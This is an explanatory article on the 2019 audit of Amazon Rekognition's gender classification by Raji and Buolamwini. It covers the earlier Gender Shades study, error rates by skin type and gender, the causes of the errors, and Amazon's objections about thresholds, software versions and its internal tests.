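# The 2019 audit of Amazon Rekognition by Raji and Buolamwini, and Amazon's dispute with AI researchers

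## Rekognition, its police customers and the first audit of face software

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial image-recognition service whose accuracy on faces was publicly disputed in 2019. In January of that year, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported in *Actionable Auditing* that the software gave the wrong gender for 31% of the darker-skinned women in their test set and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon was selling the service to police at the time, and two of its executives, Matt Wood and Michael Punke, publicly rejected the researchers' testing method. In April, a group of AI researchers defended the study and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

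Inioluwa Deborah Raji was then a researcher at the University of Toronto, and Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a coalition of scholars and activists, after face software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. She described this to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019). Wood was general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, and Punke was AWS's vice president for global public policy.

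### What the software does

Rekognition runs on Amazon's own servers. A customer's program sends an image over the internet and gets back data, so a shop or a sheriff can use the software without training a model. Amazon announced it in 2016, and the launch post, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition*, suggested uses for each of the software's two face functions. A billboard could collect demographic data about its viewers through facial analysis, which finds a face in an image and guesses attributes such as gender, age or a smile, without identifying the person. A door could check an employee's face against a badge photo through facial recognition, which compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, either one to one or against a database.

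AWS publishes the facial analysis output for one sample photograph. It includes a box around the face and coordinates for the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Most attributes have a score: male (99.6%), beard (86.2%), not smiling (93.4%) and calm (72.8%). Age is given as a range, 32 to 48. The output does not identify the person. The gender result is relevant here because the audits tested gender classification, the task of labelling a face male or female.

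To use facial recognition against a database, a customer first submits a set of known faces. Rekognition extracts a face vector from each one, a string of numbers that represents the face's features, stores it in what Amazon calls a collection, and discards the image. When the customer submits a new photograph, the software compares the largest face in it with those in the collection and returns the matches in order of similarity, according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*. In AWS's sample search, one photograph returns nine stored faces, with similarity scores from 99.98% down to 97.93%. Each match comes with an identifier and a file name, which the customer has to trace to a person in its own records. The results do not include gender, and whether Rekognition's errors in classifying gender were evidence about its accuracy in matching faces became a central point of the dispute.

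A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100% in Rekognition. A confidence threshold is the score below which a user discards the software's answers. Amazon sets the threshold for face searches at 80% unless the customer changes it. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software identifies two different people as the same person, but also misses more true matches.

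### Police use and the opposition to it

The best-documented police customer was the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon. For its first trials, the office uploaded 300,000 mugshots, some dating back to 2001, and indexing them in Rekognition took about three days, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. By April 2019 the collection held roughly 350,000, O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported that the office ran the software as many as 20 times a day, citing emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation.

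In one case that a deputy demonstrated to the press, investigators took a face from a surveillance camera and searched the mugshots for it. POGO notes that the system returned the five closest faces, however low their scores. Chris Adzima, the office's senior information systems analyst, told O'Brien that a human made the final decision, so the software's bias did not carry over into any action. His argument holds only if an officer looking at five similar faces can tell when none of them is the suspect.

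The county also signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon to learn about the company's plans for the product, and later cited the agreement to withhold documents from the ACLU, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*.

Police in Orlando, Florida, tried a real-time system, which scans everyone who appears in a video feed and compares each face with a watchlist. *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018) reported that the city let its first contract lapse in June 2018 but left open the possibility of a return. According to POGO, a real-time pilot was running there in 2019. Washington County ruled out real-time use, citing Oregon law and its own policy. Few other police customers were publicly known, and the ACLU pressed Amazon to name every agency that had bought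 the software.

Opposition to these sales grew in mid-2018. In May a coalition including the ACLU sent Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, a letter that Human Rights Watch signed and published. It objected that governments could use Rekognition to follow protesters and immigrants, a concern that better accuracy would not resolve. According to an ACLU timeline (2018), 19 investor groups warned Bezos in June that the product could hurt Amazon's stock, and employees asked him that month to stop selling it to police. The ACLU tested the software's accuracy in July. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that the ACLU searched a database of 25,000 arrest photos for every sitting member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings, and got 28 false matches. The test cost $12.33. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made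 up 20% of Congress, though 28 cases are a small sample for measuring a racial gap. An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that an 80% threshold suited photos of hot dogs and chairs, and that the company advised police to use 95% or higher. A day later Wood put the figure at 99% and, as GeekWire reported, announced that Amazon had rerun the test at that level against 850,000 faces with no misidentifications. The rerun showed the results a careful customer could get, while the ACLU had tested what customers would get if they left the settings unchanged. Amazon's own advice had also varied, as a post it wrote with Washington County in 2017 used a threshold of 85%.

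### Gender Shades

Some months before the ACLU tested facial recognition, *Gender Shades* (February 2018) examined facial analysis. Buolamwini wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research. It reported a black-box audit, a test of a system from outside using only its inputs and outputs. In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran photographs through the gender classifiers of IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, and compared the results with their own labels. The audit did not include Amazon. None of the three companies stated in its documentation how well its classifier did on existing benchmarks.

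Such figures would have revealed little about darker-skinned women anyway, because the usual datasets contained so few of them. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of celebrity faces, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, covered 500 people, of whom 4.4% were darker-skinned women by Buolamwini and Gebru's labelling. On a set like that, software that got a third of the darker-skinned women wrong and everybody else right would still score above 98%. Many collectors also used face-detection software to gather their pictures, so faces that the software missed never entered the dataset.

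Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures with known identities, and their governments post the photographs under permissive licences. The researchers picked countries with a high share of women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the skin-colour range.

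The researchers sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades of skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Three annotators, including the researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist then supplied the definitive skin type. Types I to III were grouped as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". Mistaking one type for the next would usually leave a face in the same group, which matters because the labels came from photographs rather than an instrument. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as White. For gender, the researchers relied on names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did.

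The result was 589 darker-skinned and 681 lighter-skinned faces. From the percentages in the paper, that works out at about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
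| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Judged by the last column alone, all three products look roughly 90% accurate. But darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark and at least 61% of each product's errors. Skin type alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, while all three products did badly on darker-skinned women.

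Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would ordinarily mean the share of wrong answers among all the faces given a particular label. Their figures fit a simpler definition, the share of each group whose gender the software got wrong. On that reading, IBM's software misclassified about 94 darker-skinned women and 60 other people. Those 154 mistakes in 1,270 faces give an error rate of 12.1%, which matches the overall rate in the paper.

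A more serious worry is that skin type in the benchmark nearly matches continent. Only 3.1% of the European parliamentarians were darker-skinned, and the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so bad photographs might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on South Africa, whose 437 portraits were of consistently good quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people, and the gap remained. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. IBM's error rate for the same group was 33.1% and Face++'s was 36.0%. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to estimate their error rate precisely, but the results make it unlikely that photo quality explains the whole gap. The researchers thought dark skin might go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as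 a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training images. They did not conclude that dark skin by itself caused the errors.

The portraits were also easy for the software to analyze because the subjects faced the camera in steady light, with neutral or smiling expressions. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled images.

Of the three products, only IBM's returned a confidence score with its answer. The scores were close to 1, the maximum, for lighter-skinned faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so they were at least lower where the software made more errors. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so their customers could not set a confidence threshold.

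## How the 2019 audit worked and what it found

Raji and Buolamwini designed the 2019 study to test whether publicly naming companies in *Gender Shades* had led them to fix their products. Raji tested the companies' software during a summer 2018 internship at the MIT Media Lab, according to Do (2019). The study retested software from the three companies in *Gender Shades*, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which it called the target companies. It also covered two non-target companies, Amazon and Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police. Kairos, a small face-recognition company, had responded publicly to *Gender Shades* even though that audit had not covered its software. If public naming had led companies to fix their products, the targets should have improved more than the other two.

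### The procedure

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini submitted the PPB portraits to all five services, using access that any software developer could buy. Because they tested the services directly, the errors came from the companies' own software and not from an app built on top of it.

Where a service scored both genders, the researchers took the label with the higher score as its answer, even if that score was low. They left out faces that a service failed to detect and compared the other answers with the benchmark's labels. The error rate for a subgroup is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of detected faces:

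err(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[g(i) ≠ y(i)], summed over every face i in S

S is the set of detected faces in the subgroup, and |S| is the number of faces in that set. The software's label for face i is g(i), and the benchmark's label is y(i). The term in square brackets is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree.

Leaving out undetected faces makes software that misses many of them look more accurate, but the effect here was small. Amazon's 31.37% error rate on darker-skinned women matches 85 errors among all 271 women in that group, so Rekognition probably detected every one. Microsoft's 1.52% matches four errors among 263 or 264 women, which suggests that its software missed seven or eight.

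Counting answers with low confidence scores made a bigger difference. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%, and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

### The results

The error rates in August 2018, in per cent, were these:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
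|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 16.97 | 0.63 | 2.37 | 0.26 | 4.41 |
| Kairos | 22.50 | 1.30 | 6.40 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Amazon | 31.37 | 1.26 | 7.12 | 0.00 | 8.66 |

Amazon's results amount to about 110 mistakes among the 1,270 parliamentarians. Rekognition labelled about 85 darker-skinned women and 21 lighter-skinned women as men, and about four darker-skinned men as women. Nearly all the errors were therefore women labelled as men, and darker-skinned women accounted for more than three-quarters of the total, though they made up about a fifth of the benchmark.

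A rate based on 271 people is fairly rough. The 95% confidence interval around Amazon's 31.37% runs from about 26% to 37%. For lighter-skinned men, zero errors in 385 faces is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two groups. It is less certain that Amazon did worse than Kairos, because the interval for Kairos (about 18% to 28%) overlaps with Amazon's. These intervals account only for chance and can't be used to predict how Rekognition would do on people who look different from the parliamentarians of six countries, or on worse photographs.

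All three target companies had improved. Between May 2017 and August 2018, the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates fell from 20.8 to 1.52 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM. Most of the change came from lower error rates for darker-skinned women, which fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Each product's overall error rate also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

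The results for Amazon and Kairos were closer to the target companies' results from a year earlier. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was between the 2017 rates of Microsoft (20.8%) and Face++ (34.5%). Amazon's position surprised the researchers, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

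Raji and Buolamwini gave part of the credit to the way the first audit became public. The process resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a computer security researcher tells a software maker about a flaw privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. On 19 December 2017, the three companies received a copy of the *Gender Shades* paper with the company names removed. The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later, along with updated results for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini proposed a similar "coordinated bias disclosure" for future audits. They also thought naming several competitors at once had helped, since a company that did nothing would look worse once a rival had fixed its product.

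IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. The order of events fits the researchers' explanation, but some of the companies' accounts support it more than others.

IBM had probably started work on its new model before it heard from the auditors. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that his team had been working on the model for eight to nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. That would put the start in mid-2017, about half a year before the auditors' notice. Puri added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark directly, so the audit may have influenced how the team finished and tested the model.

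The case for Microsoft is stronger. Microsoft said its June 2018 update addressed recent concerns about accuracy on darker-skinned people, particularly women. It reported cutting error rates for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. In the audit, its error rate on darker-skinned women fell about fourteenfold.

Fortune (2018) reported in June that Megvii had not said publicly whether it would respond to the study. Even so, Megvii's software improved the most on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language statements, so they could have missed an explanation in Chinese.

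The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for either company. To isolate the effect of naming companies, they would have needed error rates for all five before and after the first audit. Amazon might have cut its error rate on darker-skinned women from 50% to 31% over that period, or it might have made no progress. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not compare rates of improvement, but they still concluded that the first audit had done much more to reduce disparities in the targets' products than in the others. Later authors often repeat this conclusion without mentioning the missing baseline. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, cites the audit as showing that public evaluations can prompt meaningful changes.

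Companies may also have fitted their software to the PPB. A company that trained on those portraits, or adjusted its software until it did well on them, could get a better result without improving much on other people's faces. Raji and Buolamwini pointed out that nobody had shared the benchmark with the companies before the second audit. But the 2018 paper described how to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research did so for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, using 1,204 portraits downloaded in January 2018.

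Tests on other photographs suggest that most of the improvement was real. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported an October 2019 test on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each subgroup. In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst subgroups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. The test was probably easy, because the pictures came from a public dataset that developers also use for training.

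In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) retested Amazon and Microsoft on the PPB and also tested them on a large set of US mugshots. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women in the PPB had dropped to 3.3%. Its error rate was 7.1% on mugshots of African-American women (1,759 errors in 24,857 images) and 0.5% on mugshots of white men. The researchers suspected that companies might by then have used the PPB in training.

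They had also trained a classifier without the PPB, and it did slightly better on the African-American women's mugshots (17.2% errors) than on the benchmark's darker-skinned women (19.6%). The mugshots were therefore not harder in general, so Amazon's doubled error rate looks like a sign of some fitting to the PPB. Microsoft's error rates were nearly the same on both sets, at 3.7% and 4.1%. Even if fitting somewhat lowered Amazon's error rate on the benchmark, its 7.1% on unfamiliar photographs was far below the 31% of 2018.

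The celebrity test also covered tasks that earlier audits had left out. Amazon's software was 29.10 percentage points less accurate at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft's gap between its best and worst subgroups was 29.47 points. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may push companies to fix only the task that was tested. But there were again no earlier results for comparison, so age estimation might also have been improving from a worse starting point.

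### Why the software misclassified darker-skinned women

Microsoft's improvement is further evidence that poor photographs were not the main cause of the errors. If they had been, Microsoft could hardly have reached an error rate of 1.52% on the same portraits fifteen months later, unless it had trained on them. Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of factors that correlate with it.

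In August 2018, Muthukumar and colleagues measured a 17.5% error rate for IBM's service on darker-skinned women, close to what Raji and Buolamwini had found. They edited the portraits to make the skin lighter or darker while keeping the other features fixed. Lightening the skin corrected the software's answer for only 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with one editing method and 9 with another. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most two new errors.

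The IBM team had noticed that most of the misclassified women had short hair. Of the 33 darker-skinned women misclassified as men, 29 had short hair. But 72% of all the darker-skinned women in the set had short hair, so about 24 of the 33 would have had short hair even if hair length made no difference. The software correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired darker-skinned women, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Hair length clearly mattered, but the software was still less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with similar hair. By these figures, if the darker-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women did (46%), the accuracy gap between the two groups would have shrunk by less than a third.

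The team also trained new classifiers and tested them on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One misclassified 34% of darker-skinned women and 19% of lighter-skinned women. To find out what such software relies on, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each image that was enough for another classifier to label the face female. It was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. They had trained that classifier on celebrities, who tend to wear more makeup in photographs than other people. They concluded that differences in facial structure probably caused much of the disparity.

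In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and two colleagues, all affiliated with AWS, used synthetic faces to study bias. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender but were otherwise as alike as possible. Human annotators rated every image, and the researchers used those ratings as the correct labels.

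They tested two of their own classifiers, both of which had shown the familiar pattern of errors on a copy of the PPB. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. Errors were more common for women than for men, especially for women with short hair, and age, facial hair and makeup also affected the error rate. The practical advice was to train on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas an engineer who looked only at the PPB results might have added darker-skinned women.

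The method has weaknesses that could affect this result. The generator had learned mostly from white faces, and Balakrishnan and colleagues could not tell which kinds of face it was unable to produce. Synthetic faces with darker skin may have kept a facial structure more typical of Europeans. If so, the experiment tested skin colour but not the features that the IBM team suspected. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a darker-skinned woman, which gave the classifiers an extra clue about the group on which they usually did worst. The researchers did not test any commercial system, partly because companies can change their software without notice.

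Both teams found that skin tone by itself had little effect. They disagreed about hair, and the IBM team's results with cropped faces are good evidence that hair does not explain all the errors. Neither team's result contradicts the audit, which measured how often the software was wrong about darker-skinned women, whether because of their hair, the shape of their faces or something else. The cause matters more for predicting error rates in other groups, since Rekognition might have made fewer errors on darker-skinned women with longer hair or more makeup than the parliamentarians.

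Gaps in the training data could produce all of these effects, since software trained on few images of short-haired women, or of African women, has little basis for recognising them as women. Puri said that IBM had trained its new model on half a million images of a more balanced mix of people, but IBM had also changed the underlying neural network, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed. Collecting more faces also created problems, as when IBM later released a set of a million images and Raji and colleagues objected that it came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people pictured.

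Some open-source classifiers still show large disparities. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a test of three of them on faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of Black women from the older version and 58.5% from the newer one, while DeepFace correctly classified 32.5% and 58.5%. Odd-looking images might account for some of these errors, but the third classifier, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group. Its developers had built their training set to reduce demographic imbalances, which again suggests that training data contributes to the disparities. InsightFace's accuracy also fell from 76.2% on women generated to look intelligent to 32.8% on those generated to look unintelligent, so its answers depended on much more than race.

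Researchers still rely on the early audits for data on commercial services. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) takes its error rates by skin type from *Gender Shades*, and cites a 2019 test in which services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft were less accurate on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. Better training data would not solve the second problem, because the software has only two gender labels.

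## Amazon's objections and how well they hold up

Amazon responded to the audit in two AWS blog posts. Wood wrote the first, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, in late January 2019, the day after The New York Times covered the study. He called the research misleading and its conclusions false. Punke wrote the second, *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, on 7 February. It was mostly about regulation, but he also accused outside testers of using the software improperly and refusing to share their data.

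### Facial analysis and facial recognition

Wood's main objection was that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong function. Police use Rekognition to match faces, and the audit tested whether it could tell women from men. Wood wrote that facial analysis finds generic features, such as a moustache or a smile, and has no information about what makes a face unique. He added that the two functions differed completely in their technology and training data.

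The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, agreed. ITIF's *Note to Press* was aimed largely at journalists, who had reported a result about gender classification as a story about police facial recognition. ITIF pointed out that police do not use such software to find out the gender of people they encounter.

Wood's point about the technology was well supported. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) drew the same distinction in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category its developers built in, whereas facial recognition software measures how similar two faces are and has no built-in category for any particular person. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited *Gender Shades*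 and the 2019 audit as evidence against facial recognition, which neither study had tested.

Buolamwini replied that the two technologies were closely related, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She pointed out that some software fails to detect darker-skinned faces at all, which would prevent it from doing either task. This argument is weak in Rekognition's case, because Rekognition probably detected every darker-skinned woman in the PPB. She also noted that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. In August 2018, a search limited to faces that Rekognition labelled female would have excluded nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in a database like the PPB. But there is little evidence that police searched this way.

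The researchers who defended the audit in April argued that developers can train facial analysis models on facial recognition datasets, VentureBeat reported. They concluded that bias in one system was "cause for concern in the other". Their letter said that how closely facial analysis and facial recognition are related depends on the design, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Outsiders could not check Rekognition's design, and Wood gave no details to support his statement that its two functions had nothing in common.

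Wood was right that a 31% error rate in gender classification does not prove that the software matches faces badly. Qiu and colleagues later found that facial recognition software was less likely to falsely match photographs of two different people when a classifier had got the gender wrong in one of them. But when a classifier got the gender right in some of one person's photographs and wrong in others, the software was more likely to miss that they showed the same person.

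The letter depended only on a weaker claim, that such a large failure on one group is a reason to test matching on that group too. NIST's results support this claim. Grother and colleagues tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women usually had two to five times the rate of men. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found more false matches for African American women.

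Missed-match rates, however, usually differed less than threefold between groups, and Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots. Someone who used the gender audit to predict NIST's mugshot results would have been right to worry about false matches of Black women but wrong to expect more missed matches of Black people. Grother and colleagues called the two audits a "cautionary tale" because the audits had shown that a person's demographic group can greatly affect how well face software works, and that developers' software differs widely.

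The best algorithms did much better. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) pointed out that at one threshold, seven of the top algorithms had no gap in false-match rates between white men, Black men, Asian men and white women. Several had rates of 0.003% or less for Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men. Even rates this low can matter in a large search. If software compares a photograph one by one with 100,000 faces from the same group, a rate of 0.003% would produce about three false matches, and 0.001% about one. But Grother and colleagues found several search algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches, so large disparities are not inevitable.

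None of this shows how Rekognition would have performed, because Amazon did not submit it. Wood originally wrote that NIST's test suited a simple model in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. On 1 February, AWS changed the passage to say that nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside Amazon's cloud. Grother answered that other companies with cloud-based systems, including Microsoft, had submitted algorithms and that the test remained open to Amazon, as Harwell (2019) reported in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*. Testing a submitted algorithm would have given the public much better evidence than testing gender classification did, even though such an algorithm is not identical to the finished service.

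Amazon later published results from iBeta, a private laboratory accredited by NIST. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current in October 2024, reports results for six groups divided by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the software correctly matched at least 99.97185% of same-person pairs in every group and correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of different-person pairs, or at most about 1.2 false matches per million different-person pairs.

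The photographs were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so the results may not apply to stills from a surveillance camera. AWS gave only the lowest rate of each kind, so readers cannot calculate the gap between groups. It also did not explain how iBeta had paired different people. In a study that Grother and colleagues cited, pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false-match rate about a hundredfold compared with random pairs.

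More recent NIST results still show large disparities in some products. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains a small part of the difference. Searches for West African women produced false matches about 19 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, even though the database held fewer than half as many West African women. In another example, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

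NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that such gaps appear even with good photographs, and that one possible cause is a group's underrepresentation in the training data. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persisted in the latest one-to-one results.

### Confidence thresholds

Wood also objected that the results meant little without a confidence threshold. A label with a confidence score of 51% is close to a guess, and a careful customer would discard it. ITIF quoted Amazon's documentation, which recommended a threshold of at least 99% wherever a wrong classification could harm someone. ITIF argued that the researchers had overstated the problem by counting every answer regardless of its score.

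A threshold does lower the measured error rate, but partly by leaving some faces without an answer. Suppose that software classifies 100 darker-skinned women and 100 lighter-skinned men. The numbers here are invented:

| Group and threshold | Answers kept | Wrong answers | Error rate | Faces without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, no threshold | 100 | 17 | 17% | 0 |
| Women, 99% threshold | 80 | 3 | 3.75% | 20 |
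| Men, no threshold | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Men, 99% threshold | 98 | 0 | 0% | 2 |

The error rate for women falls by more than three-quarters, but the software now classifies only 77 women correctly, down from 83. Much of the disparity is now in the last column. A fair test with a threshold would therefore have to report each group's unanswered faces as well as its errors.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the results. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.46% with a 99% confidence threshold and 16.97% without one. The lower rate does not show how many women got no answer. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's confidence scores were lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned people, so a strict threshold would probably have left more darker-skinned women without an answer. ITIF cited the same two error rates but wrongly attributed the 16.97% to *Gender Shades*.

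Wood wrote that Rekognition's results were "much different" at the recommended confidence level. However, he gave a threshold for only one result, which came from a test of face matching. A threshold might have removed many of Rekognition's gender errors, but he published no figures to show this. Buolamwini added that software can be confident and wrong, and that many users keep the default settings.

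In face matching, a 99% threshold is a minimum similarity score. NIST warns that these scores are not probabilities, so a score of 99 does not mean a 99% chance that two photographs show the same person. NIST also warns that the meaning of a score can change between versions of an algorithm. The same threshold can also produce many more false matches in one group than in another.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, did not follow Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo. Menegus pointed out in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* that the office was the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged. An Amazon spokesperson called the county's work a good example of how the software could help police. According to Biometric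 Update, an analyst in Clackamas, another Oregon county, had complained that Rekognition's documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

Grother and colleagues point out that without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database produces a false lead, whatever the person's race, so differences in the software's false-match rates no longer matter. The outcome then depends on the people who review the list of possible matches, and studies cited by Grother and colleagues found that people often compare faces poorly. Wood fairly criticises how the audit reported gender errors, but his objection is a poor defence of police use in Washington County.

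### The version tested

Amazon updated its facial analysis software in November 2018, after the August test but before the results came out, so Wood was correct that the tested version was out of date. ITIF made the same point about Kairos, which had announced an update in October. The audit therefore did not measure how well the software worked in January 2019.

The objection does not undermine the result for August, when Amazon had already been selling the software for almost two years. Buolamwini also asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since some keep using older ones. Outside audits of cloud software will often be out of date when they appear, because companies can change a product faster than researchers can publish.

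Qiu and colleagues later measured a much lower error rate on the PPB, which supports Amazon's claim to have improved Rekognition. Their result does not show how much of the improvement came with the November 2018 update, and Wood gave no error rates for the versions before and after it. Wood also said that Amazon could not reproduce the audit's results, but this is hard to interpret because he did not specify which version the company had used. If it used the new one, a lower error rate would not be evidence against the August result.

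### Amazon's own tests

Wood described two internal tests. In the first, Amazon ran gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The sample was much larger than the PPB, and the test covered gender classification, as the audit had. If the software had mislabelled 31% of the African American women, Amazon would have seen about 310 errors in that group.

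But Wood did not publish the images, their source, the error rates or any confidence threshold. He compared ethnic groups without giving separate results for women and men, although the audit had found the largest errors for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini objected that outsiders could not judge the test without knowing more about the people in it.

The letter criticised Amazon for using ethnicity, a social category, in place of skin type. This seems a less serious problem, since experiments by IBM and AWS researchers found that skin tone by itself had little effect. The later mugshot study by Qiu and colleagues is stronger evidence against generalising from Amazon's test. In that study, Amazon's software still made far more gender errors on African American women than on white men. Amazon's test may have been accurate for the photographs it used, but the disparity remained on others.

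In its second test, of facial recognition, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with Megaface, a public dataset of one million images, and got no false matches at a 99% threshold. This is good evidence that a strict threshold can prevent false matches, even in a large search. But it is an odd reply to the audit, because it has no bearing on gender classification, and Wood himself insisted that the two functions were unrelated.

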